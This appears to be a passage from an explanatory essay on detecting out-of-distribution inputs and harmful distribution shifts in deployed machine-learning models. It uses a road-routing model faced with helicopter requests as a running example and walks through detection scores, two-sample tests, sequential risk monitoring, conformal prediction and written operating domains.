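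Output scores also did poorly. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, each of four output scores had an average FPR@95 above 60 per cent. With maximum probability as the score, a small network accepted 83 per cent of the ImageNet-OOD images and the largest accepted 56 per cent. Familiar pictures that contain several objects were part of the problem. The networks' label predictions for these pictures were uncertain, and output scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

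Li and colleagues found similar results for text. They took a language model already trained on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96 per cent of the time. They then gave it pairs from two other collections, SNLI, built from image captions, and QNLI, built from questions about Wikipedia. With thresholds set so that 95 per cent of familiar pairs passed, 95 to 96 per cent of the SNLI pairs also passed, which is no better than flagging pairs at random, as did 83 to 88 per cent of the QNLI pairs.

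The SNLI result may not be a failure, though. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the model may well classify the captions correctly, in which case there is no reason to stop it. Guerin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, not by whether it recognises OOD inputs. By that standard, a detector is right to accept a request for a van if the road route suits vans. Accepting the dogs is still a failure, because "airplane", "cat" and "truck" are all wrong.

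### Features that training discards

The constant-field request has a more specific problem. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, consider data that all come from one domain, such as X-rays. They divide each input into domain features x_d, which identify the domain, and class features, which determine the answer. If z is the network's internal representation, they prove that ideal training leads to

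I(x_d; z) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof assumes that training keeps as little information as it can while still predicting the answer. Domain features are constant in the training data and don't help with prediction, so ideal training removes them. For the road-map model, the vehicle field is a domain feature.

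Real training may compress less than this. Without weight decay, the random weight on the vehicle field survives and carries a little information about the vehicle. Yang and colleagues extend their result to partial compression and show that detection is unreliable if little information about the domain remains. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the loss function, which provides no gradient to preserve features that are the same for every class.

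Networks trained on medical images accepted 53 per cent of handwritten digits at the usual threshold, although a digit looks nothing like a medical scan. Yang and colleagues also tested a network that others had trained on varied images, without changing its parameters. With a nearest-neighbour score on its features, it accepted 0.9 per cent of images from other domains but 79.7 per cent of unfamiliar images from the same domain. A different network, fine-tuned on the single domain, accepted 38.9 and 61.8 per cent respectively.

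They therefore recommend two detectors in sequence. The first uses the unchanged network to check the domain, and the second uses the task network's features to look for unfamiliar classes within it. A routing company could replace the first with a check of the vehicle field, but that check would not help with an unusual car journey.

### The cost of training on outliers

Another remedy is outlier exposure, which adds a collection of unfamiliar inputs to the training data and teaches the model to be uncertain about them. The loss becomes

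E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

where x is a familiar input with the right answer y, x′ is an outlier, and u gives equal probability to every class. The constant α sets the importance of the outliers, and Li and colleagues used 0.5. Compared with an ordinary network, theirs was better at detecting most collections of new classes, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10 per cent on images that belonged to the familiar classes but differed in source or quality.

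The two goals conflict because a good classifier should ignore harmless changes. The right answer for a blurred picture of a cat is still "cat", but a network that has learned to be uncertain about unusual pictures may fail to give it. A road-map model could have the same problem if the company trained it to be uncertain about every unusual request, since a rare beach trip still has a correct road route.

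Ensembles have a different weakness, because their disagreement reflects how much the training data leave undecided, which shrinks as data are added. Li and colleagues fitted a distribution over the parameters of a network's last layer and found that OOD detection got worse as they added familiar images. They argue that with unlimited data this uncertainty would vanish even though OOD inputs would still exist. The vehicle field is an exception, because no number of car journeys would determine its weight. A method that preserved the full range of possible weights could still produce conflicting predictions for a helicopter.

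### Why a good density model can be a poor detector

A density model avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need a classifier. But whether an input came from somewhere else also depends on how common it is there. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a density model of the training data supplies only the denominator.

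Li and colleagues give an example with one variable. Familiar inputs have the distribution N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs have N(2, 1). The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is exp(2x − 2).

| x | Familiar density | Unfamiliar density ÷ familiar density |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 1 |
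| 3 | 0.0044 | 55 |

A perfect model of the familiar data gives −3 and 3 the same score, even though, if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, −3 is almost certainly familiar and 3 has a 98 per cent chance of being unfamiliar. The perfect model has an AUROC of 0.855, while a wrong model with a mean of −1 has an AUROC of 0.919. Moving the mean further towards minus infinity raises the AUROC to 0.921, the highest any score can reach here, but makes the model fit the familiar data worse and worse.

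A low density is the ideal warning if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, because their density, the numerator in the ratio, is then constant. That assumption might hold for a faulty form that submits random coordinates, but it wouldn't hold for pilots, whose destinations cluster around heliports, many of them in places where drivers also go.

The density also depends on the scale used to measure distance. If journeys of 1 km and 10 km have the same density per kilometre, the longer journey has ten times the density of the shorter one on a logarithmic scale. Changing the scale can therefore change which request gets flagged. The ratio is the same on either scale because the conversion factor cancels.

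The same conflict between fit and detection appears in real models. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to a network's features for ImageNet-1k. As they made the curves' shapes steadily cruder, the fit to familiar images got worse but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. A large image generator also failed badly at detecting pictures of textures, because it could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them.

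### When familiar data are enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examine whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. They start with a set of domains, each of which pairs a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. The algorithm receives n familiar examples, S, and returns a rule A(S). Let R(h) be the expected error of a rule h on a mixture of both kinds of input. Detection is learnable if, for every domain in the set,

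E[R(A(S)) − inf_h R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

Here inf_h R(h) is the lowest error the available rules can approach. The algorithm isn't given the share of inputs that will be unfamiliar, and the same limit ε(n) must hold for every domain. The full definition also counts errors in classifying familiar inputs, but the following example leaves those errors out.

Suppose drivers and pilots all request the journey from A to B, and a share α of the requests comes from pilots. Accepting every request has an error of α, and flagging every request has an error of 1 − α. The best rule is to accept if α is 0.1 and to flag if α is 0.9, but the car data are the same in both cases. An algorithm that flags with probability q exceeds the lowest error by 0.8q in the first case and by 0.8(1 − q) in the second, so its excess error is at least 0.4 in one of them, however many car journeys are in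 the data.

Fang and colleagues prove the general version. Detection is not learnable if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap and the available rules include one that makes no errors on familiar inputs and another that makes none on unfamiliar inputs. The distributions overlap if the inputs that could come from either one have a total probability above zero. The rules "accept everything" and "flag everything" are enough to meet the condition on rules.

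Removing the overlap doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues find that, for rules based on fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Even then, learning can be impractical. One simple approach is to accept only requests that appear in the training data. A map with 4,580 intersections, like the one of Manhattan, has about 21 million pairs of start and destination. With this approach, the company would in the worst case need roughly 770 million journeys before it could expect to flag at most 1 per cent of ordinary requests.

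Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more positive results by relaxing the definition. Uniform learning requires the same number of examples to be enough for every domain, while non-uniform learning lets the algorithm decide when it has enough, and some domains may need far more than others. The table gives their results in plain words.

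| What the designer may assume | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | Not always possible | Not always possible |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Possible | Possible if familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one changes no faster than a known limit | Possible | Possible if familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
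| They don't overlap, and familiar inputs occupy a convex region | Not always possible in two or more dimensions | Not always possible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and familiar inputs also have a density, so none of their probability sits on the region's edge | Possible | Not always possible |

A detector can fail even when drivers and pilots never visit the same points. Suppose drivers visit every point on a very fine grid except one, and pilots visit only that one. Any practical sample of car journeys leaves most of the grid unvisited, and nothing distinguishes the pilots' point from the other unvisited points. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every domain without overlap. If one request in ten is unfamiliar, this bound is 0.09, hardly better than the error of 0.10 from accepting every request.

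If every unfamiliar input is known to lie at least a certain distance from every training example, a detector can accept only inputs closer than that and never accept an unfamiliar one. The constant-field request meets this condition if the form codes a car as 0 and a helicopter as 1. Every helicopter request is then at least one unit from every car request, so a detector with a radius of 0.9 will flag all the helicopter requests. Nobody knows of a similar minimum distance for free-text requests, where a sentence about a helicopter may be very close to one about a car.

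If familiar inputs form a convex region, the detector can accept everything between the training examples. This assumption can fail for road data. At the estuary, drivers go to towns on both shores, but some of the points between those towns are in open water.

Garov and Chaudhuri also assume that the algorithm knows the share of unfamiliar inputs, so detection can count as learnable by their definition even when the distributions overlap. This is consistent with the identical-input proof. If the company knows that one in ten requests from A to B comes from a pilot, the best rule is to accept them all. An algorithm that finds this rule has learned successfully by their definition, even though it misses every pilot.

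### Broader training and expected outsiders

Li and colleagues concede that training on many classes usually improves detection, because the network learns more features that might separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Part of the benefit may come from what the earlier training contained. Among the 54 models they compared, those whose earlier training included ImageNet-21k, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, did sharply better on ImageNet-OOD. On the harder pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, a network trained only on ImageNet-1k had an FPR@95 of 80.2 per cent at best, compared with 64.4 per cent for a far larger network with broader training.

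The most direct remedy is to train a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The method works when the designer knows roughly what to expect. Li and colleagues doubt that designers of self-driving cars can know this, because each surprise may be different.

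A routing company is in a better position, because it could collect requests for helicopters, boats and bicycles and train a detector to separate them from car requests. Even a few examples may help. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines by sound, where recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, and argues that a detector should use however many outlier examples are available.

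Some poor results come from faulty tests rather than poor detectors. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found an example by accident while auditing a detector on a standard collection of documents. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than guessing. The memos were supposed to be unfamiliar, but they were a class the network had been trained on and were also in the detector's reference data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

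This correction doesn't refute Li and colleagues' argument. Across 19 corrected settings, a classifier given labelled in-distribution and OOD examples achieved AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without OOD examples did not match it. Balachandran cites their paper as related work and calls the two sets of findings complementary. But the corrected results show that an imperfect detector can be useful. For four types of document left out of training, the plain Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

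Fang and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorems that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. A distance score may be worth having for the routing company if it flags remote destinations such as the oil platform, even if it fails to flag a helicopter request between two ordinary towns.

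## Monitoring many requests for harmful change

A helicopter request between two ordinary towns may look normal on its own, but software can also examine many requests together. If beach trips made up 1 per cent of the training requests, the company expects about 10 in a batch of 1,000. Chance alone would rarely change that number by more than six or seven, so a batch with 50 beach trips is clear evidence that the mix has changed, even though no single beach trip is.

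Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried both approaches on aerial photographs. They trained networks on one collection and tested them on others that showed the same kinds of scene. On one of the other collections, a network's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent. Six scores for single photographs had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77, and at the usual threshold they failed to flag 83 to 88 per cent of the new photographs. Statistical tests on batches of 16, 32 or 64 photographs generally detected the change more often as the batches grew, though larger batches take longer to collect. One test did well even with 16. These detection rates cover only batches of new photographs, and a high rate is of little use if the test also flags many ordinary batches.

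When requests don't reveal their context, monitoring them in batches has the same limit as monitoring them one at a time. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that if the mix of requests stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic computed from them. Cobb and Van Looveren accept this limit in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2022), but they consider it a strong assumption that the inputs stay exactly the same when the right answers change. Helicopter pilots would probably favour places with heliports, and a batch could reveal that pattern, but someone would still have to find out that the new customers were flying.

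### Comparing old and new requests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a version that uses an ordinary classifier:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new requests, and label each one "old" or "new".
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
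4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Check whether that accuracy is higher than guessing could plausibly achieve.

If the requests have not changed, a classifier can do no better than guess. Its accuracy on n test requests is then approximately normal, with a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/(4n). With 2,000 test requests, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points. A company that accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would conclude that the requests had changed if the accuracy exceeded 51.8 per cent.

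Suppose 2 per cent of the new requests are constant-field requests for helicopters, and nothing else has changed. Unlike the road-map model, this classifier has helicopter requests in its training data, so it can learn to use the vehicle field. The best it can do is label every helicopter request "new" and every car request "old". That gets all the old requests right and 2 per cent of the new ones, for an accuracy of 51 per cent, so 2,000 test requests would usually be too few. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference:

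power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

Here ε is the classifier's accuracy minus ½, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. With ε = 0.01, reaching 80 per cent power takes about 15,500 test requests, half of them new. These are easy to collect because the company doesn't need the right answers to them. A direct check of the vehicle field would find the first helicopter request with far less effort, but someone has to think of checking that field, while the classifier can search every field at once.

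The classifier can also help explain a change, because the requests it most confidently labels "new" are the ones least like the old requests. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to compare research papers on different subjects, such as neuroscience and deep learning. The test had an estimated power of 1.00 for all five pairs of subjects, with 138 to 394 test examples.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples without training a classifier. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a high value to a pair of similar requests and a low value to a dissimilar pair. The usual estimate, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) sets out, is

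MMD² = (average similarity among old requests) + (average similarity among new requests) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new requests)

Suppose the kernel is 1 for two journeys that end in the same town and 0 otherwise. Half the old journeys end in town A and half in town B, but 80 per cent of the new ones end in A. The kernel averages 0.5 over pairs of old journeys, 0.68 over pairs of new ones and 0.5 over mixed pairs, so MMD² is 0.18. The estimate should be close to 0 when both samples come from the same distribution, which is the principle behind the test in *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025). To set a threshold, software can pool the requests, split them at random many times and record how large MMD² becomes by chance. The choice of kernel matters a great deal. This one ignores the vehicle, so it treats a flight to A and a drive to A as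 identical.

### Harmless changes

If beach trips rise from 1 to 5 per cent of requests, a classifier can reach an accuracy of 52 per cent. By the same formula, the company would need about 3,900 test requests to detect this change, a quarter of the number for the helicopters. But the road-map model handles beach trips well and fails every pilot, so in this case the harmless change is much easier to detect than the harmful one.

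Many expected changes would also set off such a test. Cobb and Van Looveren note that recent data are typically less varied than training data. A batch from Monday morning consists mostly of commutes, so it will look unusual every week if the company compares it with a whole year of journeys. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest accounting for the context, so that only differences the context doesn't explain cause an alarm. For example, the company could compare each Monday morning with earlier ones. This would prevent alarms about expected changes, but an unexpected change may also be harmless.

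People can't reliably judge how much a change will harm a model by how drastic it looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits that were blurred, had zigzags drawn across them, or were moved within the image. Moving the digits arguably matters least to a human reader, but it was the only change that consistently and seriously reduced the network's accuracy.

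### Tracking errors as they happen

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the model's losses instead of its inputs. For the road-map model, the loss could be 1 for a useless route and 0 for a good one. Their test uses two bounds:

- U is an upper bound on the old error rate, calculated from held-back journeys. It is correct with a probability of at least 1 − δ_S.
- L_t is a lower bound on the average error rate over the first t requests in use. The software updates it as outcomes arrive.

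The software raises an alarm if L_t > U + ε_tol, where ε_tol is the increase in the error rate that the company will tolerate. The test requires a loss with an upper limit, but no assumption about the kind of shift.

Running an ordinary test repeatedly would cause too many false alarms. If a company ran an independent test every day with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Repeated tests on a growing set of data aren't independent, but false alarms still accumulate. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary lower bound designed for a 10 per cent error rate soon exceeded that rate when they recalculated it as data arrived. Dividing the permitted error among all the tests would fix this but make real changes harder to detect.

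Podkopaev and Ramdas instead take L_t from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ_T, however long the monitoring lasts. If the shift is harmless, an alarm is possible only if U or at least one L_t is wrong. So the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

The company can check the road-map model after every request and still keep its chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5 per cent. Suppose the model fails 1 per cent of drivers, and a gambler starts with £1 and bets on failure before each request. A failure multiplies the gambler's money by 2.98 and a success multiplies it by 0.98. The average multiplier is 0.01 × 2.98 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler ever has at least £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The company therefore raises an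 alarm if the gambler's money reaches £20.

Suppose 2 per cent of requests come from pilots and the model fails all of them. The error rate rises to 0.98 × 1 + 2 = 2.98 per cent, and the gambler's money tends to grow. If the betting starts when the pilots arrive, the alarm comes after 230 to 320 requests on average. For simplicity, this example assumes that the company knows the old error rate exactly and has chosen the best bet for this change. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) builds a general monitoring method on the same betting principle.

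The choice of tolerance can hide harm to a small group. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in some experiments, count a fall in accuracy as harmful only if it is more than 5 percentage points. Every pilot gets a useless route, but by that standard the pilots' arrival is harmless, and a test that works correctly should not raise an alarm.

A long period of good results can also delay the alarm, because L_t refers to the average since monitoring began. Suppose the pilots arrive after 10,000 normal requests, and the company tolerates an increase of 1 percentage point. The average error rate would take about 10,200 more requests to pass 2 per cent, even before any allowance for sampling error. The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every request and raise an alarm when any test does. The company then has to accept occasional false alarms, but it can still limit how often they occur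 on average.

This monitoring requires true outcomes, because the loss depends on the right answer. The outcomes can arrive late, and the company doesn't need one for every request. The end of a driver's trip may be enough to show whether the route worked. A pilot is unlikely to fly the road route, so someone may have to ask the pilot what was wrong with it.

### Monitoring without true outcomes

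*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model, the error estimator, which is trained to predict how wrong the first model will be on a given input. The estimates are often poor, so the method uses them only to separate inputs that probably have high errors from the rest.

This takes two thresholds, one for the true error and one for the estimated error. The researchers choose both on data with known answers, so that the estimator catches as many high errors as possible while at most 20 per cent of the inputs it flags have low errors. In use, the software tracks the share of inputs that the estimator flags. The calculation relies on a simple inequality:

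share with high errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged despite low errors

For example, suppose the estimator flags 10 per cent of the held-back journeys. It flags 8 per cent of all the journeys correctly, because they have high errors, and 2 per cent by mistake, because they have low errors. In use, it flags 25 per cent of requests. If mistaken flags still make up at most 2 per cent of all requests, at least 23 per cent of requests have high errors. That is far above the 8 per cent flagged correctly before, so the company should investigate. The actual test also allows for sampling error and for continuous checking.

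The false-alarm guarantee depends on the "if" in that example, the assumption that the share of inputs the estimator flags by mistake doesn't rise above its old level. The company can't check this without true outcomes. A new group of customers might make requests that look difficult but that the model handles well, which would cause a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests.

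The assumption does nothing to prevent missed alarms. The estimator uses the same inputs as the road-map model, so it misses hidden-context failures if the mix of requests stays the same. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but it doesn't help the pilots. An estimator trained only on car journeys can also miss constant-field failures.

The researchers tested the method on American census data, using models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained each model on one state's data from 2014 and then applied it to other states and years. The method detected 48 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 1.9 per cent of its alarms were false. Putting the estimated errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected 1 per cent of the harmful shifts. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, so a detection rate of 48 per cent is less bad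 than it sounds. But a company would be unwise to assume that its model is working well because such a monitor has raised no alarm.

A later paper, *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), presents a method that uses disagreement between models to look for falling performance and is designed to ignore harmless changes. The method also works without true outcomes, so it can't detect when the right answers change but the inputs don't.

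Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a small number of true outcomes. They argue that the assumptions behind methods without any outcomes are difficult to validate. Their method uses a model to guess the missing outcomes, then corrects the guesses. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = guessed rate on unchecked requests + (true rate − guessed rate on checked requests)

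Suppose the guesses imply that 1 per cent of 10,000 unchecked requests failed. The company checks another 200, for which the guesses also imply 1 per cent, and finds that 3 per cent failed. The corrected estimate is 1 + (3 − 1) = 3 per cent. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the guesses are terrible, although such guesses add no useful information. This approach can detect hidden-context failures because checking the sample reveals the errors.

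### Eight forecasts during COVID-19

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compared shift tests with actual harm in a company's supply-chain records. The study used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Coverage is how often the set contains the right answer. To achieve 90 per cent coverage, an engineer uses cases with known answers to choose how much probability the sets must include. If new cases resemble those, coverage should stay at about 90 per cent or higher.

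Lee trained models for eight tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated the prediction sets on records from February to July 2020, and tested them on later records. The figures are averages over 50 training runs.

| What the model predicts | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
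| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per sale | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

MMD, a classifier two-sample test and a third measure common in credit scoring detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the correlation between their results and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. They would have produced equally strong warnings for the sales office task, where nothing went wrong, and the payment terms task, where the prediction sets became almost useless.

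With only eight tasks, a correlation of 0.19 is too imprecise to rule out a strong relationship. The classifier test could also barely rank the tasks, because it distinguished old records from new ones with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy on every task. But the sales-office result alone proves that a large, easily detected shift can be harmless.

The model's own uncertainty was an even worse indicator. In the three tasks with the largest losses, the models became more confident, concentrating their predicted probabilities on a few answers, while their prediction sets missed the right answer most of the time. Someone who watched only for rising uncertainty would have thought performance on those tasks was improving.

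How heavily a model relied on its most important input was more informative, with a correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage across the eight tasks. Some of the failing models relied on the sales document number, and new documents have new numbers. The relationship was much weaker for neural networks than for the decision-tree models in the main study, so it may not apply to a road-map model.

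With quarterly retraining, coverage for the shipping condition rose by 18.9 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant after a correction for testing three tasks (p = 0.036 before the correction, 0.11 after). Coverage for payment terms rose by 15.5 points, which was also not significant, and coverage for the sales group barely rose, from 0.0 to 2.2 per cent. These results come from a single training run per task, so they are weak evidence about how much retraining helps in general. They suggest that a company shouldn't assume retraining will fix whatever caused an alarm.

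Lee also tried a method that adjusts the prediction sets as outcomes arrive. It raised coverage for the sales group by 71.8 points, but the sets grew to include 74 to 89 per cent of the 459 possible answers. Tracking coverage alone would have shown a large improvement and missed the growth in the sets.

### The records a monitor needs

When 2 per cent of the road-map model's requests come from pilots and all of those fail, overall accuracy falls only from 99 per cent to 97.0. Suppose the company checks a random sample of outcomes once, accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. The normal approximation for the sample size is

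n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.0298 × 0.9702)) / 0.0198]² ≈ 240

The approximation is slightly optimistic because failures are so rare. In an exact calculation with 240 outcomes, the company should raise an alarm at six failures, which gives it a 72 per cent chance of detecting the change.

The company could find the problem much faster by sorting the outcomes by vehicle. If helicopter requests failed only 1 per cent of the time, as car requests do, the chance that the first two would both fail would be 0.01², or 1 in 10,000, so two outcomes are enough to reveal the problem. A random sample would need about 150 outcomes to have an 80 per cent chance of including two helicopter requests, but a company that records the vehicle can pick two and check them. If it monitors 50 groups of customers this way, the chance of a false alarm from two failures in a row in at least one group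 is about 0.5 per cent.

The most important thing for the company to record is the vehicle each request is for, even if the road-map model never receives that information. The company should also keep the customer's original wording, because a language component may remove the word "helicopter" before the model runs. It needs the route the model returned, and the time of the request so that it can compare one Monday morning with another. It should record the model's version too, since an update can also cause a sudden rise in errors.

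True outcomes cost the most to collect, and collecting only the convenient ones may give the company a misleading sample. Completed trips come mostly from drivers, because a pilot who receives a road route will probably close the app and leave no outcome. The company should sample requests from every group, including abandoned ones, and have someone who knows the right answer check them. If nobody recorded the vehicle, about 240 random checks would probably still reveal that something was wrong, but the company would have to ask its customers what they were flying.

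## Operating limits and what to do outside them

The company could ask customers what vehicle they are using before the model runs, rather than after it has failed. To use the answer, the company needs an operating domain, a written statement of the conditions for which it has designed and tested the system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, quoted in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), defines the term to cover the conditions in which a component should work, including limits on place, environment and time of day. The car industry's definition, quoted in Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, adds features of the traffic and the road.

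The road-map model's operating domain could be as short as this:

| Field | Permitted values | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | car | the customer |
| Region | counties with training journeys | the coordinates of the start and destination |
| Weather | no snow or flood warning on the route | a forecast service |
| Data date | road data at most 60 days old | the company's own records |

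The software checks all four fields before it runs the model and rejects the request if any value is missing or outside the list. Only the vehicle field requires asking the customer.

The check uses information that doesn't come from the training data, so it can catch cases that a detection score misses. For example, writing "car" in the table rules out helicopters. Such rules are also simple enough for engineers to verify, which Dario and colleagues count as an advantage over monitors that learn from data.

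Unlike the other three limits, the date limit restricts how many street changes build up without identifying which streets have changed. If closures and new one-way streets make 0.1 per cent of the correct routes wrong each week, a 60-day limit keeps errors from these changes below about 0.9 per cent.

### Checking the three requests

For a hidden-context request, the company has to add a vehicle field to the form so that the pilot's input differs from the driver's. The road-map model doesn't have to change, because the software can use the vehicle for the check and then pass only A and B to the model.

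If the form opens with "car" already selected, some pilots will leave it that way. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests come from pilots, and a quarter of those pilots don't change the default. The check then passes 50 helicopter requests, and all 50 pilots get a road route. An empty field that the customer must fill in avoids this, though drivers then have to make an extra tap.

A constant-field request is the easiest to catch, since "helicopter" isn't on the list. The list is also better than a check for values absent from the training data, because the company chooses what goes on it. If tests show that the routes suit small vans, the company can add "small van" even though there were none in training. The company might still leave out tall vans, which don't fit under every bridge.

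For a free-text request, a language component has to fill in the vehicle field. "Find me a helicopter route from A to B" names the vehicle, but if the customer writes only "Find me a route from A to B", the component should leave the field empty and the software should ask. The component may instead fill in the most common value, such as "car", and the check will pass that guess just as it passes a true answer. The company should therefore accept a vehicle only if the customer stated or confirmed it.

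### A language model that calls a road-routing tool

A language model may be able to describe a helicopter accurately and still send the pilot by road. Many language models get routes from a separate program, called a tool, and turn its output into a reply. Public routing services commonly offer driving, cycling, walking and public transport. If the tool requires one of these modes, the language model may put "driving" in the request. The tool then returns the 60 km route by the bridge, and the language model presents it as a helicopter route.

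A check inside the tool would not catch a helicopter request sent as "driving", because "driving" is a permitted mode. The information about the helicopter is lost earlier, when the customer's sentence is turned into a tool request. The company has to compare the mode in that request with the vehicle in the customer's original sentence, and the list of modes should include "none of these".

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a numbered list, with software that refuses to act on a choice that looks too risky. The researchers removed the correct option from some lists, so that every choice was wrong. With the refusal rule set to allow errors in at most 10 per cent of answered cases, the system refused only 40 per cent of these lists with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and 41 per cent with one of 4 billion. The 41 per cent is an average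 over three training runs that refused 72, 14 and 38 per cent, so it is a poor guide to what any one run would do.

The models did better in another test, where the list included "none of the above" as well as 15 purposes. Half of the requests matched none of the 15. The larger model, without further training, was right 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent on familiar tasks. The two tests used different requests, so they don't isolate the effect of the extra option, and the models are small by current standards. But the option is easy to add, and without it a tool has to make a wrong choice for every request that, like the helicopter route, matches nothing on the list.

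### Limits of a written domain

A request can pass every check and still get a bad route. Ryan and McDermid argue that the domain people write down may differ from the one in which the model works. People divide conditions into categories such as fog and rain, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for the network. Their examples include an image network that labelled street art as a bus and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

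Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers probe the trained model to find its real domain, then build safeguards for the gaps. This is a position paper without an experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. Still, their concern applies to route finders. The Manhattan model trained on shortest paths often failed after a single wrong turn, even though "car, Manhattan, clear weather" would have described those trips correctly.

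Even the training data may not match the written domain. Dario and colleagues checked a public collection of 12,212 artificial runway images against the range of positions and angles they had specified for a landing aircraft. Only 64 per cent fell within that range.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used those images to compare three kinds of runtime monitor, software that checks a system while it is working. The task is to find the runway in a picture taken from an aircraft that is about to land. They divide monitors by what they examine:

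- An operating-domain monitor checks the conditions of use. Theirs compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges, which include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a sideways angle of at most 4 degrees.
- An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data. Theirs measures an image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are), and rejects the image if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training images.
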